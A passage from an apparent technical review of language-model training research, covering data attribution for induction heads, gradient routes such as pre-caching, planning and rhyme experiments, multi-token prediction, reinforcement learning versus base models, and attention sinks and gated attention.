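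The measure is also a problem. Şahin and colleagues calculated a similar score using only tokens that a model couldn't predict by copying. The sudden improvement seen in normal training disappeared, and the normal model no longer differed significantly from the one they had trained with little incentive to copy. The usual score seems to measure mostly copying, which would explain why it changes with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues' result is good evidence that repetitive text promotes both the heads and copying from context, but much weaker evidence about tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt.

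### This run or a new one

"Which training examples caused this?" can be a question about one particular training run or about the average across new runs. We could find an example's effect on a particular run by repeating the run without it, keeping the same starting weights and data order. The average effect is how much the result would change, on average, if we trained new models without the example. Suppose that deleting a document lowers a head's score by 0.06 from one random start and raises it by 0.02 from another. If these are the only two starts and are equally likely, the average effect is a fall of 0.02, which is correct as an average but isn't the effect in either run.

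Ilyas and Engstrom separate the two by splitting the expected error of a prediction:

expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

A better method can reduce the first term. The second comes from the random choices in training, so no method that uses only the data can remove it. If an experimenter fixes those choices, the second term becomes zero and questions about one specific model have exact answers. Averaging these answers over many seeds gives the average effect on new models, but not the effect on any one of them.

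Biderman and colleagues say that researchers often confuse these questions. They also point out that data seen later in training has more influence on the final model. A document from the last few hundred steps may strongly affect one model only because it came late. If the data were reshuffled for each new run, the same document would usually come earlier and matter less.

Chen and colleagues kept Pythia's original seeds and data order, so their deletions mainly show how particular samples affected particular runs. Their broader claim that repetitive text makes induction heads form faster has other support. The synthetic patterns had this effect in models of four sizes, and Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition directly.

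Even a correct account of which text helped to form an ability may be a poor guide to choosing training data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, note that such text may add little once the model has the ability. They also distinguish removing a document, changing its weight and replacing the whole data mixture, because an estimate of one change's effect may not hold for another.

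Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025), who used influence scores to find the source of toxic language in a model of 160 million weights. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Deleting half of them reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised about 2% of individual tokens during training, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 and the model's fluency stayed within normal limits. Matlin and colleagues add that a successful change to the data doesn't prove that the explanation behind it was right.

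## Experiments that change the training objective

The next-token loss scores each prediction only on the next token, yet trained models represent many things that don't help predict that token. In "The teachers near the desk are", representing "teachers" as plural hardly helps to predict "near", which could follow a singular noun just as well. It helps four tokens later, when the model has to choose between "is" and "are". To find out how such features arise, researchers have blocked parts of the training signal. They have also trained models on other objectives to see what models don't learn from next-token prediction.

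### Three routes for the gradient

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace features that seem useless for next-token prediction back to the gradient that produced them. They treat a feature as a direction in the residual stream at one layer and position, and call it useless for the next token if an optimal predictor of that token would not need it.

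A feature can get a training signal directly from the loss on the next token. It can also get one from the loss at later positions, because attention heads there read from the position that holds the feature. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) named this route pre-caching in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In the example, an error in predicting "are" travels back through attention to "teachers" and strengthens the plural feature there. The third route, circuit sharing, exists because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. In "The teachers are", the plural feature helps predict the next word, so training builds weights that detect plural nouns. The same weights also detect plural nouns in the longer sentence.

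To separate the routes, Rofin and colleagues calculate the gradient twice, once normally and once with a stop-gradient at the chosen layer and position. The stop-gradient leaves the model's predictions unchanged but prevents any gradient from passing back through that activation. If Lⱼ is the loss on the prediction made at position j, and Lⱼ* is the same loss with the stop-gradient at position i, then

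∇L = [∇Lᵢ − ∇Lᵢ*] + Σ_{j≠i} [∇Lⱼ − ∇Lⱼ*] + Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ*

The total gradient is the sum of the direct, pre-cached and shared parts. Suppose the prediction at position i contributes a gradient of −0.30 for one weight, and all the other predictions contribute −0.50. If the stop-gradient changes these to −0.10 and −0.35, the direct part is −0.20, the pre-cached part is −0.15 and the shared part is −0.45, which add up to the total gradient of −0.80.

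This equation holds for any feature, so it doesn't show which route mattered most. To find out, Rofin and colleagues measure how far each part of each update moved the feature towards its final form. They don't know the final form until the first run ends, so they have to train the model twice with the same seed and data order, which takes too much compute for large models.

### Blocking a route

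Wu and colleagues also introduced myopic training, which blocks pre-caching. Attention heads can still read from earlier positions, but the loss at one position sends no gradient to the activations at another. Rofin and colleagues block circuit sharing by using one set of weights up to a certain position and a separate set after it. They leave the direct route open in every experiment.

The first experiments used artificial sequences of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of three. In the easier task, the first ten tokens are random and the rest repeat whichever token was most common among them. In the harder task, the rest repeat whichever token most often followed "A". A two-layer transformer can solve the harder task with a circuit much like an induction head. A head in the first layer marks the tokens that come after an "A", and a head in the second layer collects the marked tokens. In the random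 half, these marks don't help the model predict the next token.

| Accuracy on the first non-random token | Most common token | Token that most often followed "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| No circuit sharing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| No pre-caching | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.96 | 0.76 |

Without pre-caching, the models couldn't learn the harder task properly, though they still did much better than random guessing, perhaps by using cruder statistics. Blocking circuit sharing did not hurt performance because gradients could still flow from the second half back to the first through attention. In the models with separate weights, pre-caching clearly built the feature that marks a preceding "A". In the normal models, no route clearly contributed more than the others, and Rofin and colleagues suspect these models had learned a less robust shortcut.

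Wu and colleagues had earlier found a large effect in a task with numbers. At each position, the model had to output either the current number or a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten. Normal two-layer models learned to calculate and store the sine of each number as it arrived, even when only 1% of positions required the sum. At 1%, their error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero.

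In both tasks, the stored information is useless at first by design. In ordinary text, by contrast, the preceding token often helps to predict the next one. A head that attends to the preceding token could therefore get a direct training signal, and an induction head could later use what that head stores. Wu and colleagues use the term "breadcrumbs" for information that the model computes for the present prediction and that also turns out to be useful later.

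### The Othello board

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over each other's discs. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves and reported that it had learned to represent the board, though it never saw one. Vafa and colleagues later found that this representation was fragile, especially when two different board positions allowed the same next moves.

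The gradient decomposition offers an explanation. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random games and counted a square as relevant if switching the colour of its disc would change the legal moves. Linear probes were more accurate on relevant squares than on irrelevant ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for how much each route contributed to the final representation, where positive numbers mean the route helped.

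| Route | Squares relevant to the next move | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For squares that are irrelevant to the next move, the direct signal can't be distinguished from zero, but the signals from pre-caching and circuit sharing are positive. This makes sense because a disc on such a square may matter several moves later, and the same square is relevant in many other positions. The model therefore learns about these squares from a weaker signal, which would explain why it represents them, but less reliably. Circuit sharing seems to contribute more than pre-caching, so much of this knowledge may come from reusing the same weights rather than from preparing for later moves.

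Blocking pre-caching still made the model considerably worse. A myopic model trained less stably, never predicted moves as well, and represented the board much less clearly. But the attribution results come from a single seed, so the intervals don't reflect differences between training runs. To save computation, Rofin and colleagues measured only the 16 central squares at every fourth move. The results also varied a good deal over the course of a game.

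### Pre-caching in ordinary text

Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories. The average loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 without pre-caching, so the myopic models typically gave the right token less than half as much probability. Yet probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both, and the signal for these features was mostly direct. A word's part of speech helps to predict the next word, so simple syntax can develop without any preparation for later positions.

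One feature, a token's position in the original story, did depend on pre-caching. The models saw 64-token excerpts, and the researchers tested whether the models' activations encoded this position. In the middle layers, pre-caching contributed more to the feature than the direct signal did.

Wu and colleagues had found that myopic training raised the loss much less. They trained the GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million weights, on web text, and the loss was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. In another experiment, they trained a model to focus on the next token while reading its information about earlier positions from a finished normal model. Its loss was 3.26, just 0.02 below the normal model's, so preparing for later tokens made the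 normal model very slightly worse at predicting the next one.

The two studies used different models and data, and they also seem to have stopped the gradient at different points. Wu and colleagues let later losses train the matrices that determine what a head matches and copies from earlier tokens. Rofin and colleagues describe stopping the gradient after those matrices, which would prevent later losses from training them. This stricter restriction would make it hard for the heads to learn what to copy, which might explain part of the larger gap.

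The effect of pre-caching may also depend on model size. When Wu and colleagues further trained Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, with and without pre-caching, the performance gap between the two versions grew with model size. These models had already been trained normally, so the experiment partly measures how well they perform without features they had already learned.

### Look-ahead in Gemma 2 and Claude

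A feature that helps with later predictions needn't represent any particular future word. Rofin and colleagues tested whether the two go together in Gemma-2-2B, using features from a sparse autoencoder. They removed one feature at one token and measured how much the model's probabilities changed at the next position and at later ones:

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

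If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.02 and the later ones by 0.10 in total, Q is 5. The feature with the highest Q, about 13,700, responded to class and method definitions in program code. A feature for the article "An" had a Q of 0.011. Q is measured on the finished model, not during training, so it can only be suggestive evidence of how a feature arose.

The researchers then trained a linear map on the model's activations to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. If the model were preparing those tokens in advance, the map should rely most on features with a high Q. Instead, the map's reliance on a feature was negatively correlated with that feature's Q. They conclude that look-ahead in language models comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

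This result can be consistent with the rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where changing features at a line break changed the word that ended the next line. The Gemma result concerns thousands of features and general text. A linear map trained on such text would learn whatever helps most often, so a mechanism that operates only in couplets would hardly affect it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found both patterns in the same models. In general text, its probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than overall word frequencies did, but in couplets, probes at the line break could often predict the rhyme, which was about as far ahead.

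The two measurements are therefore compatible, but the Claude result conflicts with the conclusion drawn from Gemma if that conclusion is meant to cover every kind of look-ahead in every language model.

Claude and Gemma may also differ on the same task. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B the Claude experiment's line about grabbing a carrot. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features that promoted "habit" had an effect only immediately before that word. Gemma did prepare ahead when it wrote code to sort pairs by their second item, activating a feature for the "1" several tokens before the code needed it. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket too early, and the code failed its test.

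Researchers also disagree about how much evidence is needed to say that a model plans. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) require a representation of a future word that both causes the model to produce that word and shapes the words leading up to it. They found a simple case in Qwen-3, a family of open models. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model with 14 billion weights activates features for "accountant", which raise the probability of "an" over "a". Suppressing such features made "an" less likely in examples like this. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights had similar features but chose "an" less reliably.

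In couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models met only half of this requirement. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) got a more positive result from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They steered the models towards a different rhyme by adding a vector to the activations at the end of the first line. Then they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. It supplied the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the middle of the line had been leading up to it. This test may be more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, because in theirs the model still had the first line and the altered rhyme features,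 so it could find the rhyme whatever the middle of the line contained.

The position of the intervention also matters. Changing the activation at the last word of a couplet's first line would alter the rhyme even in a model that prepared nothing and only attended back to that word when it needed a rhyme. Ma and Rui therefore compared interventions at that word and at the line break after it. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the line break produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break accounted for most of this effect. The same replacement had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could decode the rhyme from the line break. Since Llama is much larger than Gemma, size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the rhyme information it stores at the line break.

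None of these rhyme studies decomposed the gradient during training, so they can't show whether pre-caching built the rhyme features.

### Where next-token training fails

Pre-caching works only if the losses on later tokens provide a useful training signal. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which that signal soon disappears. They asked whether next-token training can fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place. This differs from the familiar objection that small errors accumulate when a model generates text. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, only 13% of 200-token answers will be free of errors, but the model has still learned to predict individual tokens very accurately, and a program that checks its work might correct the answer.

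In their task, several separate paths lead out from one starting point, and the model has to write the path that reaches a given goal. For example, the prompt might list the connections in these three paths in a random order:

- S → A → B → C
- S → D → E → F
- S → G → H → K

If the goal is F, the answer is S, D, E, F. During training, the model is given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, a practice called teacher forcing. Given D, it only needs to find the connection that begins with D and copy E. It can get F from E in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

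The cheat doesn't work for the first choice, because S leads to A, D and G. A model that guesses among the three has a loss of ln 3, or 1.10 nats, on that token and nearly zero on the others. When it writes the answer on its own, it chooses the wrong path two times out of three and then follows that path without error.

The correct method is simple: start at F and work backwards to E and then D. But training provides little signal for learning it. Once the cheat predicts E and F correctly, their losses are close to zero, so almost no gradient from them flows back through pre-caching. Only the loss on D still rewards working backwards, and it doesn't separately reward the intermediate steps. Both transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, failed in this way, so attention isn't the cause.

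Choosing D correctly would still lower the next-token loss, so the objective favours the right solution, but gradient descent doesn't find it. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their explanation by hiding the correct earlier tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the prompt. This solved the problem in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the role of teacher forcing as a hypothesis. It notes that hiding the tokens didn't work consistently, but counts the successes as further evidence for the explanation.

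Another possible remedy is to change the order of the text. If the model wrote the path from F back to S, it could find every step by looking up a single connection. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) takes a related approach to the same failure by rearranging the tokens in the training data.

### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next n tokens from each position:

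L = −Σₜ Σ_{k=1}^{n} ln pₖ(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here pₖ is the probability the model assigns to the token k places ahead, and n = 1 is ordinary next-token training. When n is at least 3, a feature that helps predict only the third token ahead gets a direct training signal, whereas under next-token training it would have to rely on pre-caching or circuit sharing.

With n = 3, the model in the example has to predict D, E and F from only S and the prompt. Predicting F is easy because the prompt gives it as the goal. Predicting E then requires finding the connection that leads to F, and predicting D requires one more step of the same kind. This turns one difficult problem into a series of easier ones, and the cheat doesn't work because the model can't see D when it predicts E.

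*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) analyses a circuit of this kind, which reasons backwards from the goal. The paper proves that, in the set-up it studies, multi-token training finds this circuit and next-token training can't. It also covers planning tasks such as Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. This proof explains why the objective matters, but it applies to large language models only to the extent that its assumptions hold for them.

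Researchers can isolate the objective's effect on learning by using multi-token prediction only in training and having the model generate one token at a time afterward. If the model then performs better, the improvement must come from what it learned and not from using several predictions at once during generation. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) uses this approach, with a single output layer for all the future tokens and a small additional layer for each distance ahead. An earlier design by Gloeckle and colleagues gave each distance its own output layer.

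Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that next-token training has similar trouble with harder tasks, such as writing stories. Whether it does probably depends on how much the correct earlier tokens reveal about later ones. In their puzzle, the earlier tokens determine all the later ones. Most text isn't fully determined this way, so the losses on later tokens still reward useful preparation. This would explain how models trained to predict the next token can fail at such a simple puzzle and still learn to choose "an" before "accountant".

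### What reinforcement learning adds

The Clever Hans cheat earns no reward in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate the whole answer itself and a wrong first step makes the rest of the path wrong. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained on their own output may therefore face more pressure to plan, but they didn't test this.

But reinforcement learning has a weakness that imitation doesn't. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability p. Under the next-token loss, the gradient on the right answer's logit has a size of 1 − p. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to the same logit is

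p(1 − p)

At p = 0.25, the two gradients are 0.75 and 0.19. At p = 0.0001, they are almost 1 and 0.0001. Some algorithms rescale the rewards, but the model still learns nothing from a problem if every attempt at it fails. Reinforcement learning should therefore be better at strengthening what a model sometimes does than at teaching it something it never does.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using models trained with automatically checked answers. The measure was pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

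pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model (one that has had only the main next-token training) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. If each problem gets 100 attempts and one success is enough, the base model scores 99.4% on average and the trained model only 50%.

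The paper found this pattern in real models. Models trained by reinforcement learning did better than their base models with few attempts but worse with many. The base models could already generate the kinds of reasoning that the trained models used. The paper concludes that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base model and don't extend beyond it. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers, could add new patterns of reasoning. This difference fits the gradients above, since imitation can teach an answer that the model would almost never have found on its own.

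A high pass@k can be misleading, however. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of finding it within 1,000 attempts, so a correct answer doesn't prove correct reasoning. Even if a base model could produce the right steps by chance, that is weak evidence that it already has the ability. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time and will, for practical purposes, have gained a capability, even though no single step is new.

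The result also describes the models and training methods of early 2025, so it doesn't set a permanent limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, usually one that starts with easier problems. The expression p(1 − p) suggests why this might work, since practice on easy problems could raise the success rate on harder ones enough to give training some successes to reinforce.

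Since pass@k measures only answers, other researchers have looked inside the models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) froze all of a model's weights and trained a single steering vector, which the model adds to its activations at one layer. At many layers, this recovered a substantial part of the improvement from training all the weights. One vector is very small compared with a whole model, so it probably can't contain a new method of reasoning and more likely changes how the model uses mechanisms it already has. Vectors with similar scores may still work in different ways, since a vector at the last layer changed the output differently from vectors at earlier layers.

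Studies of other kinds of post-training have found broadly similar results. Nainani and colleagues compared Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The base model already prepared for later tokens in some coding tasks, but less successfully than the tuned model. Maar and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models generally had higher planning scores than their base versions. These comparisons suggest that tuning improved an existing mechanism, but they don't show which part of the tuning was responsible.

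*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to separate having a mechanism from learning when to use it. It studies thinking models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. In its hybrid model, the base model writes the text, and a thinking model's activations determine when to add vectors that trigger particular kinds of reasoning. The paper argues that if the hybrid performs like the thinking model, then the thinking model has mostly learned when to use mechanisms that the base model already had.

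The separation isn't entirely clean, because the vectors could have carried some of what the thinking model had learned about how to reason into the hybrid. They were trained to make the base model predict the thinking model's next token at places where the two models disagreed.

Vectors taken from the base model's own activations avoid this problem. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) used such vectors to study backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. A vector from the base model was about as effective as one from the reasoning model at making the reasoning model backtrack, but neither made the base model backtrack. So the representation existed before the reasoning training, which seems to have connected it to a new use. "Learning when" may be too weak a description of this change, because activating the representation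 at the right moment wasn't enough to make the base model backtrack. Reasoning models can also learn by imitation, so this experiment alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning would make the same connection.

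## Experiments that change the architecture

The data and the objective determine which predictions lower the loss, but the architecture limits which mechanisms a model can use to make them. Sometimes this limit matters little. For example, transformers, Mamba and RWKV all learn word statistics in the same order. But when Chan and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on the same data, only the transformers became able to learn from the prompt. To find the cause of such a difference, researchers change one part of the architecture, train again, and check how the mechanism and the capability changed.

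### A shortcut to the previous token

An attention head computes its weights from two kinds of vector, a query qᵢ at the current position and a key kⱼ at each position it can read. The score sᵢⱼ is their dot product divided by the square root of their length, so it is high when the two match. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

An induction head normally needs an earlier layer because a key in the first layer depends only on its own token. In "The cat sat", the first-layer key at "sat" contains no information about "cat".

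Olsson and colleagues removed the obstacle with a small change they called smeared keys. They gave each head one extra trainable number, α, which mixes every key with the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

The function σ converts α to a number between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 0.3, the key at "sat" is a mix of 30% its own key and 70% the key at "cat", so a query for "cat" can match it directly and one layer is enough.

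If induction heads cause the sudden improvement in in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it too. They did, although ordinary one-layer models never do, and in larger models the improvement came earlier than usual. This is better evidence than induction heads and the improvement appearing at the same time in ordinary runs, because the experimenters made copying easier and this changed whether and when the improvement occurred. But smeared keys help any mechanism that looks up a token by its predecessor, and Şahin and colleagues later found that the usual in-context learning score mostly measures copying. Olsson and colleagues rated this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, where smeared keys made less difference.

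### Why attention collects on one token

Softmax attention weights are all positive and add up to 1. Lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the weights, because it divides the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same number. A head must therefore distribute all of its attention even when nothing in the text is relevant.

Trained transformers usually put the surplus attention on an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sink as an uninformative token that gets a disproportionate share of attention. The sink is often the first token, and the paper reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token frequently gets the most attention in 98% of heads.

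A sink lets a head output almost nothing, because the head's output is a weighted average of value vectors (W_V xⱼ in the earlier notation) and the sink's value vector can be close to zero. If the first token's value vector has a length of 0.5 and the other value vectors have a length of 10, a head with 95% of its attention on the first token has an output no longer than 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10, or about 1.

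Some attention heads seem to be active on some inputs and dormant on others. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. A head in Llama 2-7B is active on program code and dormant on Wikipedia articles.

### A task that requires a sink

In March 2026, Ran-Milo proved that at least one task requires sinks, so sinks are not always an accident of training. In this task, each sequence begins with a start token that has no content. The remaining tokens have random content, and one of them is marked as the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens after the start token, up to and including the trigger. At every other token, it must output zero.

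The theorem for single-layer models concerns any model whose largest error is small enough. At every position except the trigger, such a model must give the start token at least 1 − ε of its attention, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random sequences. Both ε and δ can be as small as one likes, provided the permitted error is small enough to match. The proof assumes the opposite and reaches a contradiction:

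1. Suppose an accurate model gives a fair share of its attention to ordinary tokens at positions where it should output zero.
2. The value vectors of those tokens must then be close to zero, or they would show up in the output. (Looking at very short sequences rules out the possibility that several large values merely cancel.)
3. Content varies continuously, so two of these tokens must differ clearly in content even though both have values near zero.
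4. Place each of the two between the start token and the trigger. The correct averages differ by half the difference between the tokens. But the model now gets almost nothing from either token, so its two outputs can differ only along the direction of the trigger's own value vector. For a suitably chosen pair, that leaves a large error at the trigger.

A token has the same value vector for every position that attends to it, so that vector can't be near zero when the head should be inactive and also informative when the trigger arrives.

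ReLU attention replaces the softmax weights with max(0, sᵢⱼ), divided by the number of positions. These weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be zero. Ran-Milo constructed a ReLU model that solves the task exactly and never attends to the start token. Among small trained models, single-layer softmax models put nearly all their attention on the start token when there was no trigger, while ReLU models put almost none there. The proof also works for other kinds of attention in which the weights must add up to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never increases the weight of another. This ties the sink to the normalisation rather than to some other property of softmax.

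Such a proof holds for any training data, optimiser or random start, which no number of retraining experiments could establish. But it covers only this task. For models with several layers, it guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position, and one head in a trained four-layer model had almost no sink. The proof also leaves out feed-forward layers, which in a full transformer could in principle cancel an unwanted output afterwards, so it can't by itself explain why real language models have sinks in so many heads.

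### Adding a gate

If heads use sinks because they can't otherwise output nothing, giving them another way to do so should make the sinks disappear. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output Y by a gate:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW_θ)

Here X is the residual stream at the current position, W_θ is a trained matrix, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. Where the gate is 0.02, it removes 98% of the output, whatever the attention weights are. The main comparison used models with 15 billion weights, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

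| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on first token | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.8% |
| On each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.8% |
| One gate value for each head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.1% |
| Same gate for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.1% |
| On the value vectors | 0.221 | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.2% |
| Fixed, whatever the input | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.0% |
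| Unable to go below 0.5 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.1% |

The attention sink almost vanished when each head had its own gate that was computed from the current token and could close. When the gate couldn't go below half open, the sink stayed nearly as strong as before. A gate on the value vectors only partly reduced the sink, probably because it depends on the token being attended to and can't adjust to the current token.

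However, removing the sink can't be the only reason gates help. The half-open gate left the sink in place and still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to non-linearity. In ordinary attention, the matrices W_V and W_O amount to a single linear step, and a gate between them allows more complicated functions. When they put the gate after W_O, where it wouldn't have this effect, perplexity hardly changed (6.017). The extra weights don't explain the gain either. Using one gate value for each head added only 1.6 million weights, yet it lowered perplexity more than adding 400 million weights elsewhere in the model did.

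Qiu and colleagues found the largest difference when they extended the models to longer texts. After training on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, models with and without gates scored 79.8 and 79.5 on RULER, a test of using long contexts. The researchers then changed how the models encode position so that they could read 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, the gated model's score fell to 72.9 and the ungated model's to 37.9. At 128,000, they scored 58.8 and 31.7. The researchers suggest that sinks adapt poorly to the new position encoding, but acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation. The gate also allowed training at learning rates that made an ordinary model diverge, so it changes several things at once. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) states that it remains unclear how such gates suppress sinks.

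### Doing nothing and filtering noise

A gate can help an attention head in two ways that are easy to confuse. It can suppress the head's output when nothing in the text is relevant, or it can filter noise out of that output when something is. Noise is likely because, under superposition, a value vector carries unneeded features along with useful ones, and a weighted average passes on both.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, supplied the two separately. For abstention, Wang added a "phantom" to the softmax, a place for attention to go that contributes nothing to the output:

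Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ))

Each head has its own trained value of b. If three tokens all have a score of 0 and b is 3, the phantom gets 20.1/23.1, or 87%, of the attention. For filtering, Wang applied a gate to each value vector, computed from that vector alone. The models had 10 to 350 million weights, with three random starts for each design. Models that shared a start also saw the same data in the same order. The table shows how much the phantom reduced the loss and how much further adding the filter reduced it.

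| Weights in the model | Gain from abstention (nats) | Further gain from filtering (nats) | Filtering's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.0185 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| 50 million | 0.0068 | 0.0065 | 49% |
| 124 million | 0.0052 | 0.0054 | 51% |
| 350 million | 0.0103 | 0.0089 | 46% |

In the smallest models, gates help mainly by letting heads abstain, but at 124 million weights filtering matters just as much. The last row is less certain because the gains from abstention at that size varied widely across the three runs (0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026).

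The share of attention on the phantom rose from 12% in the smallest models to 54% in the largest, so larger models don't need abstention less. Wang suggests that the phantom helps them less because larger models without one are better at imitating it with a sink. At 124 million weights, the ordinary model put 6% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was 0.42 times the usual length. At 350 million, the figures were 11% and 0.36. This explanation is plausible, but these measurements compare the two largest sizes, while the clear fall in benefit came between 10 and 124 million. At both of the largest sizes, the sink also got only about a fifth as much attention as the phantom did in the matching model.

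Another experiment gives better evidence that the two functions are distinct. In trained models with 124 million weights, Wang added irrelevant material to the shortest quarter of each head's value vectors. At a moderate dose, this raised the loss by 0.110 nats in the ordinary model, 0.021 in the model with a phantom, and 0.042 in the model with a filter that blocks short vectors. The phantom model put 20% of its attention on the corrupted vectors, compared with 36% in the ordinary model. The filter model put 44% on them, so it must have removed the irrelevant material after attending to them. When the dose was high enough to make the corrupted vectors long, they passed through the filter, which then did more harm than good.

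OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a much larger model built with a phantom, also behaves as the theory predicts. It puts between a third and a half of its attention on the phantom and little on the first token. This confirms what happens to the sink at that size, but it doesn't show how much either function improves the loss.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in transformers that process images. Some have value vectors near zero, so attending to them does almost nothing, as expected. Others have value vectors of ordinary size and pass the same information to every position. Adding gates eliminated the first kind and increased the second. If language models have both kinds, the total attention on a sink won't show which mechanism an architectural change has affected.

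### Gather and aggregate heads

Transformers and state-space models differ much more. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. A state-space model's fixed-size state reduces the compute needed to process long texts but makes it harder to recover an exact detail, such as a phone number from several paragraphs earlier.

State-space models often match transformers on tests of knowledge but do worse on MMLU, where the model must answer with the letter of the correct option. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traced this difference to a few heads. A gather head collects each option's letter and words at the line break that ends the option. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt attends to these line breaks, mostly to the one for the correct option,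 and copies the information needed to answer with that option's letter.

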